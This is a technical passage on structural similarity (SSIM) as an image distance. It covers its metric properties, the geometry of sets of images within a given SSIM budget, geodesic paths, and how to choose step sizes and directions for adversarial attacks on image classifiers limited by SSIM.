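The last row is for multi-scale SSIM, which Wang, Simoncelli and Bovik introduced in 2003. It compares the images at five resolutions, halving the size each time, and multiplies the results after raising each to a fractional power. The power for the finest resolution is 0.0448. Averaging each block of 2 × 2 pixels turns all three patterns into the same flat grey, so the coarser resolutions contribute factors of 1 and only the finest affects the result. With the usual powers, the figures in the table violate the triangle inequality, so the square root of 1 − multi-scale SSIM is not a metric. Without the root,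 the relaxed inequality with K = 2 fails as well, because the direct distance is about 0.183, six times the two legs' total of 0.030. Clipping negative values doesn't change these results, because none of the values here is negative. Programs do need clipping for other images, because raising a negative number to these fractional powers doesn't give a real number.

In the three-factor version of SSIM, whether the triangle inequality holds also depends on the constants. This version splits S2 into a contrast term, with the constant C2, and a correlation term, (σ_xy + C3) / (σ_x σ_y + C3). Authors usually set C3 to half of C2, so that the two terms multiply to exactly S2. With a smaller C3, the triangle inequality can fail. Take a checkerboard of amplitude 0.02 (about 5/255), its inverse, and a flat grey image of the same brightness. With C2 = 0.0009 and C3 = 0.0001, each pattern is at d =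 0.555 from the grey image. These two distances sum to 1.109, but the patterns are 1.265 apart. With the usual C3 they are 0.970 apart, and the inequality holds.

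## What does the set of images within a given SSIM distance look like?

For a single window, the patches within a given SSIM distance of the original form a simple convex shape, which is larger when the original has more contrast. The SSIM score for a whole image averages many windows, so the set of images within a given distance no longer has this simple shape. An attacker can completely ruin a few windows and stay within the distance if the rest barely change.

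Limiting D = 1 − SSIM or its square root d can give the same set of images. For example, SSIM ≥ 0.95, D ≤ 0.05 and d ≤ √0.05 ≈ 0.224 are equivalent, so the shape of the set does not depend on which of the two is a metric.

### One window: a ball that is off centre

Take one patch, subtract its mean, and scale the result so that its length equals the patch's standard deviation σ. Call this vector a, and let u be the same vector for the altered patch. With the constants at zero, the altered patch is at structural distance d2 = c from the original when

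‖u − a‖² = c² (‖u‖² + ‖a‖²).

For c below 1, expanding the left side and completing the square gives

‖u − a/(1 − c²)‖² = c²(2 − c²)‖a‖² / (1 − c²)².

The allowed patches fill a ball with centre a/(1 − c²) and radius c‖a‖√(2 − c²)/(1 − c²). Brunet and colleagues derived this for vectors with two entries in their companion paper, and the algebra is the same for any number of entries. The centre is a copy of the original patch with more contrast, so the original lies off-centre.

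For S2 ≥ 0.95, c² is 0.05, and the ball has centre 1.053a and radius 0.329‖a‖. An attacker who changes only the contrast can multiply it by any factor from 0.724 to 1.381. These limits are reciprocals because, with zero constants, multiplying the contrast by a factor gives the same d2 as dividing by it. Every patch in the ball also has a correlation of at least 0.95 with the original.

As c grows, the ball expands and its centre moves away from zero. For the constraint S2 ≥ 0.5, the centre is 2a and the contrast can change by a factor of up to 3.73. At c = 1, the boundary becomes a flat plane through zero, perpendicular to a, and every patch that is not negatively correlated with the original is allowed. For c between 1 and √2, the boundary is a sphere on the opposite side of zero, and every patch outside it is allowed. At c = √2, that sphere shrinks to the point −a, the inverse of the original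 pattern.

A positive C2 makes the ball slightly larger without moving its centre. *Optimizing Image Quality*, by Brunet, Channappayya and colleagues, gives the general radius. In the scaling used here, the squared radius gains a term C2·c²/(1 − c²). Without this term, the ball around a flat patch would have radius zero.

The same formula in one dimension gives the allowed range of mean brightness. At S1 ≥ 0.95, a patch with a mean of 0.5 can have any mean from about 0.36 to 0.69. A black patch can brighten by only 0.6/255, less than one grey level in an 8-bit image.

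Pochimireddy and colleagues limit S1 and S2 separately in their attack. They describe the S1 limit as two half-spaces and the S2 limit as a sphere. The sphere restricts only the deviations from the mean, so in the full space of pixel values it is a cylinder along the direction of uniform brightening. The S1 limit cuts off the cylinder at both ends. If the window has Gaussian weights, the cylinder's cross-section is an ellipsoid, because pixels near the edge of the window have less weight and can change more.

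### Where the distance is quasi-convex and where it is convex

A function is quasi-convex if, for every value, the points where the function is at or below that value form a convex set. Balls and half-spaces are convex, but the outside of a ball is not. The squared distance d2² is therefore quasi-convex only on the original's side of the plane, where u·a ≥ −C2/2. Brunet and colleagues proved this in 2012. *Optimization of Structural Similarity in Mathematical Imaging* adds that on the other side, the points where d2² is at or above any given value form a convex set. An attack with a small budget in every window never crosses the plane, though Hameed and György include the half-space as an explicit constraint in their attack.

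Quasi-convexity makes optimization easier. *Optimization of Structural Similarity in Mathematical Imaging* finds the image closest to a target under convex constraints by picking a trial distance and checking whether any image within it meets the constraints. Each check is a convex problem, for which reliable methods exist. Each check also halves the range of possible distances, so 11 rounds narrow it from 2 to less than 0.001. A convex allowed set also helps an attacker whose image is outside it, because exactly one image in the set is nearest.

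Convexity is stronger than quasi-convexity. A convex function's value halfway between two points never exceeds the average of its values at those points. Brunet and colleagues proved in the same 2012 paper that, with C2 = 0, d2² is convex on a teardrop-shaped region around the original patch a, with its tip at zero. The region contains a ball centred on a with radius (√3 − 1)‖a‖, or about 0.73‖a‖. At S2 ≥ 0.95, the furthest allowed patch is 0.38‖a‖ from a, so the whole allowed set lies inside this region.

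The theorem concerns d2² because d2 is not convex, even close to the original. Raising a patch's contrast by 20% gives d2 = 0.128, and raising it by 10% gives 0.067, more than the half that convexity would allow.

These results cover the two factors separately, but a budget on SSIM limits their product. For one window and a tight budget, the allowed set is still convex. The condition S1·S2 ≥ 0.95 is the same as

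1/S2 ≤ S1/0.95.

The left side is a squared length plus a constant, divided by a linear function of the altered patch, so it is convex wherever that linear function is positive. The right side is concave for every mean that the budget allows. The points where a convex function is at most a concave one form a convex set. A function that is not convex can still have convex allowed sets, so the non-convexity of √(1 − SSIM), which led Pochimireddy and colleagues to turn to separate limits, doesn't rule out a convex allowed set.

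### Small changes in one window

When the change δ is small, D is approximately a weighted sum of squares. Write m for the mean of δ in the window and var(δ) for its variance. The two fractions become

1 − S1 = m² / (μ² + (μ + m)² + C1)

1 − S2 = var(δ) / (σ² + var(x + δ) + C2)

For a small change, μ + m is close to μ and the variance of x + δ is close to σ². D is the sum of the two fractions minus their product, and the product is negligible because it contains the fourth power of the change. This leaves

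D(x, x + δ) ≈ m² / (2μ² + C1) + var(δ) / (2σ² + C2).

The denominators depend only on the original patch and determine how much a change of a given size adds to the SSIM distance. A given change in brightness adds less to D when the patch is bright, and a given change in pattern adds less when the patch already has a strong pattern.

A given SSIM budget allows much larger perturbations in textured patches than in flat ones. Suppose pixels run from 0 to 1, the budget is S2 ≥ 0.95, and the attacker adds a pattern uncorrelated with the patch. The exact formula then allows var(δ) to reach (0.05/0.95)·(2σ² + C2).

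| Standard deviation of the original patch | Largest standard deviation of the added pattern | On the 0–255 scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (flat) | 0.007 | 1.8 |
| 0.05 | 0.018 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.033 | 8.5 |
| 0.2 (strong texture) | 0.065 | 17 |

The quadratic approximation gives limits 2.5% lower in every row. The same budget allows a pattern more than nine times as strong on the textured patch as on the flat one, whereas an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows the same pixel changes on both. If an attacker raises half the pixels by 8/255 and lowers the other half, in a pattern uncorrelated with the patch, S2 falls to 0.48 on the flat patch but only to 0.99 on the patch with σ = 0.2.

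This agrees with masking, an effect in human vision where texture hides changes that would be obvious on a plain background. Brunet, Channappayya and colleagues point out that 1 − S2 models masking by giving more weight to distortions on flatter patches.

The quadratic approximation fails at smaller perturbations where the denominators are small. For a black patch brightened by m = 2/255, or about 0.008, it gives 0.62, but the true D is 0.38. The approximation leaves m² out of the denominator, which on a black patch is accurate only when m is much smaller than √C1 = 0.01.

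### Many overlapping windows

The SSIM of a whole image is an average over windows, so its quadratic form is the average of the windows' forms:

D(x, x + δ) ≈ δᵀG_xδ

G_x = (1/P) Σ_j [ M_j / (2μ_j² + C1) + V_j / (2σ_j² + C2) ]

Here P is the number of windows, and μ_j and σ_j are the mean and standard deviation of the original image in window j. The matrices M_j and V_j, used as quadratic forms, give the squared mean and the variance of the change in that window. If w_j is the vector of the window's weights, with zeros for pixels outside the window, then M_j = w_j w_jᵀ and V_j = diag(w_j) − w_j w_jᵀ.

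Nakagawa, Kato and Suzuki (2020) give this construction for windows with equal weights and constants of zero in *Quantitative Understanding of VAE as a Non-linearly Scaled Isometric Embedding*, and credit earlier work by Kato and colleagues. They use it to analyse variational autoencoders (VAEs), neural networks that compress and reconstruct their input. The constants matter for photographs because without C2 the formula would divide by zero in any flat window.

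With the usual 11 × 11 windows, each pixel away from the image's border belongs to 121 windows, and the effect of changing it depends on the contrast in all of them. A pixel of plain sky next to a building shares windows with the building's edge, so changing it adds less to D than changing a pixel of the same colour in the middle of the sky. Because the windows overlap, G_x also has off-diagonal entries, which link any two pixels that share a window and so are at most 10 rows and 10 columns apart.

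For small changes δ, the allowed set is close to an ellipsoid, δᵀG_xδ ≤ 0.05. The ellipsoid is long in directions that change bright or textured areas and short in directions that change dark or flat ones.

### What the average allows

The ellipsoid approximates the set poorly when changes are concentrated in a few windows. In a flat window whose mean stays the same, D equals var(δ)/(var(δ) + C2), which grows quickly at first but stays below 1 however strong the added pattern is. The quadratic form is unbounded. For an added pattern with a standard deviation of 0.09, or 23/255, it gives D = 9, while the true value is 0.9.

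Averaging can therefore produce an allowed set that is not convex. For example, a flat mid-grey image might have 20 separate windows and a limit of SSIM ≥ 0.95, which means an average D of at most 0.05. Adding the pattern of standard deviation 0.09 to either the first or the second window gives an average D of 0.9/20 = 0.045, so both altered images are allowed. The image halfway between them has both patterns at half strength. Its D is 0.692 in each of the two windows, and the average is 0.069, which is over the limit.

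This example is possible because, as Brunet, Channappayya and colleagues note, a sum of quasi-convex functions need not be quasi-convex. A sum of convex functions is convex, so the average of (1 − S1) + (1 − S2), the square of the additive metric, is convex as long as every window stays inside its own convex region. A limit on the average can still let some windows leave those regions. In a flat window, 1 − S2 is convex only until the added pattern reaches a standard deviation of 0.017, or 4.4/255, where D is 0.25. Beyond that point, equal increases in the standard deviation add less and less to the distance.

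An attacker can exploit this ceiling by concentrating the changes in one place. If the original window is flat, D stays below 1 whatever replaces it, so a budget of SSIM ≥ 0.95 lets the attacker replace the contents of 5% of the windows with anything. On a flat 224 × 224 image with a window centred on each pixel, a 40 × 40 square touches 50 × 50 = 2,500 of the 50,176 windows, just under 5%. The attacker could draw a clearly visible black-and-white object in that square, and the SSIM of the whole image would still be above 0.95.

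The same limit of 1 applies to textured windows if the new content is uncorrelated with the old, although an inverted copy of the old pattern can bring D close to 2. Such concentrated damage is harder to keep within a given SSIM distance on a small image, because even a small mark affects a large share of the windows being averaged. On a 32 × 32 image, a single pixel can belong to 121 of 1,024 windows, or 12%.

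Brunet, Channappayya and colleagues suggest scoring an image by its worst window instead of its average, arguing that the most visible error attracts the eye. They also note that the maximum of several quasi-convex functions is quasi-convex, because an image is within the limit only if every window is, and the overlap of convex sets is convex. The square root of the worst window's D is still a metric, since the largest of several metrics obeys the triangle inequality. Under this rule, the attacker could no longer draw the object on the flat image, because each window would have to meet the limit separately. But a single poor window would decide the whole image's score.

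### Shortest paths between images

D levels off because it compares the original with the final image directly. Another kind of distance adds up the small changes along a path of intermediate images. Richter (2011) used this approach in *From index to metric*. He noted that the triangle inequality might fail because human vision cannot compare images that are too different, or because the index is defective. He chose the second explanation and treated SSIM as a local approximation of a true distance, the length of the shortest path through a curved space of images.

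The length of a path is the sum of d over small steps along it, in the limit as the steps shrink to zero. In one window with SSIM's constants set to zero, a small change of pattern from u to u + δ has length ‖δ‖ / (√2·‖u‖), so the same change is longer when the pattern is fainter.

The shortest path is a logarithmic spiral, a curve whose distance from the centre grows by the same percentage for every degree of turn. Let r be the pattern's contrast and θ the angle through which it has turned away from the original pattern. The squared length of a small step is ½[(dr/r)² + dθ²], and dr/r is the change in ln r. On a graph of ln r against θ, path length is therefore ordinary length divided by √2, and the shortest path is a straight line. That line becomes the spiral in the original coordinates.

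In *Geodesics of the Structural Similarity index*, Brunet and colleagues give the resulting path between two whole images in closed form. The mean brightness and the contrast each change by a constant ratio per unit of time, while the pattern turns at a constant rate. If ω is the angle whose cosine is the correlation between the two patterns, the length of the path is

√( ln²(μ_y/μ_x) + ln²(σ_y/σ_x) + ω² ) / √2.

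They suggest using these shortest paths for transitions between photographs and compare one with a linear cross-fade. Halfway through a linear fade between two uncorrelated patterns of equal contrast, the contrast has dropped by 29%, while on the shortest path it stays constant. If the two images have mean brightness 0.2 and 0.8, the mean at the halfway point is 0.4 on the shortest path and 0.5 in the linear fade. Equal ratios of brightness therefore count as equal distances, which matches Weber's law, the finding that the smallest change in brightness people notice is proportional to the existing brightness. Richter had shown that his distance reduces to Weber's law in particular cases.

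Path length and d are nearly equal for small changes but differ for large ones. The comparison below is for a single pattern whose mean stays the same, with the constants set to zero.

| Change to the pattern | d | Length of the shortest path |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast × 1.1 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Contrast × 2 | 0.447 | 0.490 |
| Contrast × 4 | 0.728 | 0.980 |
| Contrast × 16 | 0.936 | 1.961 |
| Inverted, same contrast | 1.414 | 2.221 |

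The path for quadrupling the contrast is exactly twice as long as the path for doubling it, and path length has no upper limit. A path between two images is never shorter than d, because d is a metric and small steps cannot add up to less than the direct distance. In the feature space of the kernel proof, d is proportional to the length of the straight line between two points. The shortest path must stay among the points that represent images, so it is usually longer than that line.

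For standard SSIM, d is already a metric, so path length is more useful for multi-scale SSIM, whose root violates the triangle inequality. For small changes, 1 − S^p is approximately p(1 − S), so a fractional power only rescales the local quadratic form and leaves path lengths well defined. *A Global Image Fidelity Metric* (2013) extends the method to multi-scale SSIM and interprets the distance between two images as the number of almost invisible changes needed to turn one into the other.

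With the usual constants, Brunet and colleagues had to solve an equation numerically to find the path. These constants also allow a path to pass through flat grey, which is infinitely far from any pattern when they are zero. A path from a pattern with σ = 0.2 to its inverse has length 4.16 if it fades to grey and then brings up the inverse, but 2.21 if it passes through unrelated patterns at constant contrast. For a faint pattern with σ = 0.02, the path through grey is shorter, at 1.19 compared with 1.52.

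Limiting an attacker's path length instead of d makes little difference for one window with a tight budget. At S2 = 0.95, d is 0.224 and the path length is at most about 0.228. The difference can be large when the measure is averaged over many windows. If an attacker adds a pattern with σ = 0.2 to one of 20 separate flat windows, the average D is 0.049, just inside a budget of 0.05, but the average squared path length is 0.216, more than four times the budget. A limit on path length would therefore rule out much of the concentrated damage that SSIM allows. But Richter notes that in most cases there is no explicit formula for the distance, and overlapping windows share pixels, so the path cannot be solved for each window separately.

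## How should a gradient step be sized when the distance is not a norm?

An attack limited by SSIM should measure its steps in d = √(1 − SSIM). For small changes, d grows in proportion to the change, as a norm does, while D = 1 − SSIM grows with the square of the change. SSIM also changes the best step direction, because it is far more sensitive to some pixel changes than to others. Both points hold whether or not the distance is a metric. The triangle inequality matters only for bounding the total distance that several steps can cover.

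### Dividing a gradient by its distance

Under L2, PGD divides the gradient g by its norm and multiplies by the step size. The obvious equivalent for another distance is to measure how far x + g is from x and scale the gradient to match. For a step that should cover a distance a, this gives

s = a · g / dist(x, x + g).

The formula is exact only if the distance scales in proportion to the change, so that dist(x, x + cg) = c · dist(x, x + g) for any positive c. Every norm has this property. Without it, the distance covered depends on the gradient's length, which is unrelated to how far the attacker wants to go. For example, multiplying the loss by 100 makes the gradient 100 times as long without changing the attacker's problem.

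A distance can be a metric and still lack this property. On the number line, √|x − y| satisfies all four metric axioms; the triangle inequality holds because the square root of a sum is never more than the sum of the square roots. Suppose the gradient is 4 and the attacker wants to cover a distance of 1. The gradient's distance from zero is √4 = 2, so the formula gives a step of 4/2 = 2, which covers √2 ≈ 1.41. With a gradient of 400, the formula gives a step of 400/20 = 20, which covers √20 ≈ 4.47. The correct step is 1 in both cases, since √1 = 1.

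The error follows a simple pattern. If doubling a change multiplies its distance by 2^p, the formula covers a distance of

a^p · dist(x, x + g)^(1 − p).

This equals a for every gradient only if p = 1. For √|x − y|, p is ½. For D, p is 2 for small changes δ, because D is then close to the quadratic form δᵀG_xδ, which quadruples when δ doubles. The correct scaling factor for D is therefore √(a / D(x, x + g)), which is the same as switching to d and dividing by d(x, x + g).

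### Testing the division on one patch

Take a patch with a mean of zero and length 1, neglect the constants C1 and C2, and let the gradient be perpendicular to the patch, with a mean of zero and length t. Then

D = t² / (2 + t²) and d = t / √(2 + t²).

Suppose the attacker wants d = 0.05, or equivalently D = 0.0025. A step of length 0.0708 reaches this exactly. The table shows what the division formula gives for gradients of different lengths.

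| Length of the gradient | d reached when dividing by d | d reached when dividing by D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0499 | 0.333 |
| 0.1 | 0.0501 | 0.0355 |
| 1 | 0.0611 | 0.0053 |
| 10 | 0.336 | 0.0180 |
| 100 | 0.962 | 0.174 |

Dividing the gradient by d works well for short gradients. It fails for long ones because d levels off near 1, so dividing by it hardly shortens them. Dividing by D is unreliable at any length. With a gradient of length 0.1, the step reaches D = 0.00126, about half the target, and with a gradient of length 0.01 it overshoots the target D by a factor of 44.

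Repeating the division, each time dividing the step by its own distance, corrects the error for d. Starting from the gradient of length 10, the first division gives a step with d = 0.336, the second gives 0.0530, and the third gives 0.0500. Each round brings the change closer to the range where d is proportional to it. Repetition doesn't help with D. Starting from a gradient of length 0.1, the step's length at first alternates between 0.050 and 0.100, and it settles only after hundreds of rounds.

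Another remedy is to shorten the gradient before measuring it. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) does this for LPIPS by measuring the distance over a short probe in the gradient's direction, dividing by the probe's length to get a slope, and assuming that the distance keeps rising at that rate. The method works for d but not for D, because D is at its minimum at the original image and so has zero slope there. On the example patch, the measured slope of D is about h/2 for a probe of length h, so a probe one tenth as long leads to a step ten times as long.

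The square root also causes a problem for automatic differentiation, because the derivative of √D contains 1/√D, which is a division by zero when the two images are identical. Measuring d over a short probe or computing the matrix G_x directly avoids this.

### The steepest step under SSIM

Getting the length right still leaves the question of direction. The best step is the one that raises the linearised loss most for a given distance. With d² replaced by its quadratic form, the problem is to

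maximise gᵀδ subject to δᵀG_xδ ≤ η²,

where η is the step size in d. The linearised loss has no maximum of its own, so the best step uses the whole allowance. Lagrange's method then requires the gradient of the objective to be a multiple of the gradient of the constraint:

g = 2λG_xδ, so δ = G_x⁻¹g / (2λ).

Putting this into δᵀG_xδ = η² gives 1/(2λ) = η / √(gᵀG_x⁻¹g), and therefore

δ = η · G_x⁻¹g / √(gᵀG_x⁻¹g).

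This step raises the linearised loss by η√(gᵀG_x⁻¹g). If G_x is the identity matrix, the step reduces to the ordinary L2 step. Doubling g doubles both the numerator and the denominator of the step formula, so the step doesn't depend on the gradient's length. Laidlaw and colleagues derived the same formula for LPIPS, with a matrix computed from a neural network in place of G_x.

For a single window with n equally weighted pixels, inverting G_x takes one line. Split g into its mean ḡ, repeated at every pixel, and the remainder g − ḡ. Then

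G_x⁻¹g = n · [(2μ² + C1) · ḡ + (2σ² + C2) · (g − ḡ)].

The inverse multiplies each part of the gradient by the denominator that SSIM applies to that kind of change, so changes that add little to the SSIM distance get larger steps.

The steepest step can move a pixel against its own gradient. For example, a two-pixel patch (0.6, 0.4) has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. If the gradient is (3, −4), its mean part is (−0.5, −0.5) and the remainder is (3.5, −3.5). These parts are multiplied by 0.5001 and 0.0209 respectively, so a uniform change in brightness gets 24 times the weight of a change in pattern. The resulting step is proportional to (−0.18, −0.32), which lowers the first pixel even though its gradient is positive.

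| Step with η = 0.05 | First pixel | Second pixel | Rise in the linearised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the gradient | +0.0062 | −0.0083 | 0.052 |
| Steepest under SSIM | −0.0143 | −0.0262 | 0.062 |

The steepest step darkens the first pixel, even though brightening it would raise the loss. Darkening both pixels together lowers SSIM so little that the increase in loss from the second pixel outweighs the decrease from the first. The step's true distance is d = 0.0494, close to the intended 0.05.

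Larger differences arise between flat and textured regions. Suppose an image has two separate windows, one flat and one with σ = 0.2, and the gradient has the same zero-mean pattern in both. The multipliers are 0.0009 and 0.0809, so the steepest step changes the textured window 90 times as strongly as the flat one. A step along the gradient changes both equally. The flat window contributes 98.9% of the squared distance for the gradient step, but only 1.1% for the steepest step. At the same d, the steepest step raises the linearised loss 4.8 times as much as the gradient step. By Kantorovich's inequality, this is the largest possible advantage when the multipliers differ by a factor of 90.

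The attacker must choose which image to compute G_x at. Using the current image makes η the distance between successive iterates, as in PGD. Reusing the matrix from the original image saves computation but loses some accuracy as the attack proceeds. For example, at S2 ≥ 0.95 a window's contrast can change by a factor of up to 1.381, which nearly doubles 2σ².

### Solving for the step when windows overlap

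The usual form of SSIM uses overlapping windows, so the inverse of G_x has no simple formula. For a 224 × 224 greyscale image, G_x has 50,176 rows and about 2.5 billion entries. Most are zero, because a pixel shares windows with at most 441 pixels, including itself. The entries of the inverse are generally nonzero, so storing it would take far more memory.

An attacker doesn't need the inverse, only the solution z of the equations G_x z = g. The conjugate gradient method, which Hestenes and Stiefel published in 1952, finds it by repeatedly multiplying a vector by G_x. It proceeds as follows:

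1. Start from z = 0, with the residual r = g and the search direction p = g.
2. Move z along p by the amount rᵀr / pᵀG_xp, which is the best distance to move in that direction.
3. Subtract the same multiple of G_xp from r, so that r is again the part of g that G_x z fails to match.
4. Choose the next direction as the new residual plus a multiple of the old direction, with the multiple set so that p_newᵀG_xp_old = 0. Later moves then don't undo earlier ones.
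5. Repeat from the second step until the residual is small.

For SSIM the multiplication is cheap. Write A_j = 2μ_j² + C1 and B_j = 2σ_j² + C2 for the two denominators in window j, w_ji for the weight of pixel i in that window, and m_j for the weighted mean of a vector v there. Then

(G_x v)_i = (1/P) · [ v_i · Σ_j w_ji / B_j + Σ_j w_ji · m_j · (1/A_j − 1/B_j) ].

Computing every m_j means blurring v with the SSIM window. The last sum is a second blur. The first sum doesn't involve v, so a program needs to compute it only once per image. Each multiplication therefore takes about two blurs and involves no neural network.

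The number of iterations needed depends on how much the multipliers vary. One window with equal weights has only two different multipliers, so two iterations give the exact answer. If the largest multiplier is κ times the smallest, each iteration multiplies the standard bound on the error by (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1). For the flat and textured windows above, κ is 90 and this factor is 0.81. In a flat white window, the multipliers are 2.0001 and 0.0009, so κ is about 2,200 and the factor is 0.96. Laidlaw and colleagues use five iterations for LPIPS. Five may be too few for SSIM on images with large flat areas, although the bound is for the worst case and convergence is often faster.

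The iterations can safely be stopped early because every intermediate z raises the linearised loss. The first iteration gives a multiple of g, the direction of the L2 step, and later iterations turn z towards the steepest direction. The attacker can set the length separately by taking δ = ηz / √(zᵀG_x z), so an inaccurate solution affects the direction of the step but not its size.

### Correcting the length of a large step

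The quadratic form becomes less accurate as the step grows. For a change of pattern perpendicular to the patch, if the predicted distance D is q, the true D is q/(1 + q), so the step falls short of the intended distance. For a change in contrast, the prediction can be too high or too low. With the SSIM constants set to zero, the quadratic form gives D = 0.005 for raising or lowering a patch's contrast by 10%, but the true values are 0.0045 for raising it and 0.0055 for lowering it.

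For one window whose mean stays fixed, the allowed patches form a ball, and the exact best step moves to the ball's centre and then one radius along the gradient. With the constants at zero and d2 = 0.05, this raises the patch's contrast by 0.25% and then moves it along the gradient by 0.0708 times its original length. The quadratic form omits the rise in contrast and gives 0.0707 for the second move. At S2 = 0.95, the rise is 5.3% and the second move is 0.329, compared with 0.316 from the quadratic form. The quadratic step is therefore nearly exact for the small steps of an iterative attack and slightly off for a single step that uses the whole budget.

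With many windows, the average can be small even when one window changes a lot. Suppose an image has 1,024 separate flat windows and the gradient is zero in all but one. A target of d = 0.05 for the whole image means an average D of 0.0025, so the quadratic form allows q = 2.56 in that one window. The true D there is 0.72, and the whole image reaches only d = 0.027.

Bisection corrects such errors. The attacker keeps the direction of the step and searches along it for the length that gives the intended distance:

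1. Find one length that is too short and one that is too long, by doubling or halving the quadratic step.
2. Compute SSIM at the midpoint.
3. Replace whichever end is on the same side of the target, and repeat.

Ten rounds narrow the range by a factor of 1,024. Each round needs one evaluation of SSIM and none of the classifier. D keeps increasing along the ray as long as S2 is not negative in any window, so that part of the ray contains at most one correct length, and it may contain none. In the example with 1,024 windows, the one changing window can't contribute more than 1/1,024 to D, so d can't exceed 0.031 in that direction.

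Pixel values also have to stay between 0 and 1, and clipping them changes the distance. The search should therefore measure SSIM after clipping.

The same search can bring an image back inside the budget by finding where the straight line from that image to the original crosses the budget's boundary. To the accuracy of the quadratic form, this point is the nearest allowed image under d, though generally not in L2.

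### How far several steps can go

Because d is a metric, T steps of size a end at most Ta from the starting point, as they do under a norm. This doesn't hold for D. A step of size a in D has size √a in d, so T steps can cover at most T√a in d, which is

T² · a

in D. Small steps in a constant direction come close to this limit, since the quadratic form makes D grow with the square of the total change. Ten steps of D = 0.0001 can therefore reach about 0.01, not 0.001. To reach a budget of D = 0.05 in steps of 0.0005, an attack needs at least 10 steps, not 100.

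Applying the relaxed triangle inequality, with its constant of 2, one step at a time gives a much weaker limit, because each application doubles the bound on everything that remains. For ten steps, the total is 1,534a instead of 100a. Splitting the path in half, then into quarters and so on, avoids this. Eight steps need three levels of splitting, which multiply the sum of 8a by 2³ and give 64a, the same as T²a.

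Under multi-scale SSIM, the sum of the step lengths doesn't necessarily bound the total distance, because the square root of 1 − MS-SSIM violates the triangle inequality. The steepest step can still be computed, since it needs only a local quadratic form.

### Converting the 2.5ε/T rule

A common rule of thumb, which practitioners usually trace to Mądry and colleagues, sets the step size to 2.5ε/T for an attack of T steps. Two images within ε of the original can be up to 2ε apart, so steps that add up to 2.5ε can take an attack from any starting point in the budget to any other, with 0.5ε to spare. Mądry and colleagues used smaller steps, which added up to 1.33ε on MNIST and 1.75ε on CIFAR-10.

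The rule assumes that step sizes add up, so under SSIM it should be applied to d = √D. A budget of D = 0.05 corresponds to d = 0.224, and with ten steps the rule gives a step of 0.0559 in d, or 0.0031 in D. Applying the rule directly to D gives a step of 2.5 × 0.05 / 10 = 0.0125, which is four times as large in D and twice as large in d. In general, the correct step in D is 6.25 · ε_D / T², where ε_D is the budget in D and T is the number of steps.

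| Number of steps | Step in d | Same step in D | Step in D if the rule is applied to D directly | How many times too long, in d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0559 | 0.0031 | 0.0125 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 0.0140 | 0.00020 | 0.0031 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 0.0056 | 0.000031 | 0.00125 | 6.3 |

The mistake gets worse as the number of steps rises. With 100 steps, an attacker who applies the rule to D takes steps that add up to almost 16 times the budget's radius. These steps keep overshooting the edge of the budget, so the extra iterations refine the perturbation less than the attacker intended.

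The correct steps are small when measured in pixel values. In a window with σ = 0.1, a step of d = 0.0559 allows the pattern to change by a standard deviation of about 2/255. In a flat window, it allows 0.4/255, less than one grey level. An attack therefore has to keep fractional pixel values between steps and round only at the end.

Even for d, the triangle inequality only limits how far the steps can go. It doesn't guarantee that they reach a given image, because the shortest path to an image can be longer than its distance d. For one window and a tight budget, the rule's margin easily covers the difference. In the earlier example of a strong pattern in one of 20 flat windows, the path has length 0.46, about twice d. Ten steps of 0.0559 are just enough to reach that image from the original, but they leave little room for changes of direction.

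### Using the additive metric instead

Dividing by the additive metric √(d1² + d2²) instead of d makes almost no difference to step sizes. An attacker might prefer the additive metric because Brunet and colleagues published a proof that it is a metric. With d1 = d2 = 0.1, the additive metric is 0.1414 and d is 0.1411, so the step is 0.25% shorter. With d1 = d2 = 0.3, it is 2.3% shorter.

Pochimireddy and colleagues describe the additive metric as a lower-order approximation of √(1 − SSIM). The two distances have the same matrix G_x and therefore the same steepest step.

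The additive metric has the same weakness, even though it is provably a metric. In the one-patch example the mean never changes, so d1 is zero and the two distances are equal. If a gradient of length 10 is divided by its additive distance, the step therefore also reaches 0.336 instead of 0.05.

### Natural gradients

The formula with G_x⁻¹g is much older than adversarial attacks. In *Natural Gradient Works Efficiently in Learning*, Amari (1998) showed that when a matrix G defines squared length near each point, the direction of steepest descent is −G⁻¹g, where g is the ordinary gradient. He called G⁻¹g the natural gradient. In his main application, the points are the parameters of a statistical model, and G is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a small change in the parameters alters the model's predictions. In an attack under SSIM, the points are images, G_x measures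 how much a small change in the pixels alters SSIM, and the attacker moves in the direction of steepest ascent, G_x⁻¹g.

Mathematicians call such a varying matrix a Riemannian metric, and Nakagawa and colleagues use the equivalent term metric tensor for G_x. It measures only tiny changes around one point, so it isn't a metric in the sense of the four axioms. D violates the triangle inequality but still gives rise to a Riemannian metric.

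*Optimization Algorithms on Matrix Manifolds* (Absil, Mahony and Sepulchre, 2008) describes the general method. At each point, the algorithm computes the gradient relative to the local matrix, chooses a step, and maps that step to a new point using a rule called a retraction. Following a shortest path exactly is one retraction, but the method also allows others that take less computation and agree with it for small steps. Adding δ to an image's pixels is one of these, so an attacker can use the local geometry of SSIM without computing its shortest paths.

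### How published attacks choose their steps

*Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that looks for the smallest change that fools a classifier under any of several distances, including SSIM. Because these distances have very different scales, the attack chooses the first step separately for each image so that it raises the distance by a fixed amount. It finds the step's length by a line search followed by a binary search along the gradient, measuring the distance after clipping the pixels. The search avoids the division formula and works for both D and d.

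For SSIM they minimise 1 − SSIM and set the first increase to 3 × 10⁻⁵. They suggest a first increase of about a tenth of the distance expected between the original and the adversarial example. A tenth of the expected L2 distance is a tenth of the way to the adversarial example, but a tenth of the expected D is √0.1, or about 32%, of the way in a straight line. To start with a tenth of the way, the attacker would need a hundredth of the expected D.

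Rony and colleagues use SSIM only to set the initial scale of the step. The learning rate stays constant until the attack finds an adversarial example, then falls gradually to a hundredth of its initial value. Their version of RMSProp divides each entry of the gradient by a running average of its recent size. They start that average at 1 because the usual starting value of zero would make the first step far too large. The optimiser accounts for the size of past gradients at each pixel, while G_x⁻¹ accounts for how much SSIM penalises a change there, so neither replaces the other.

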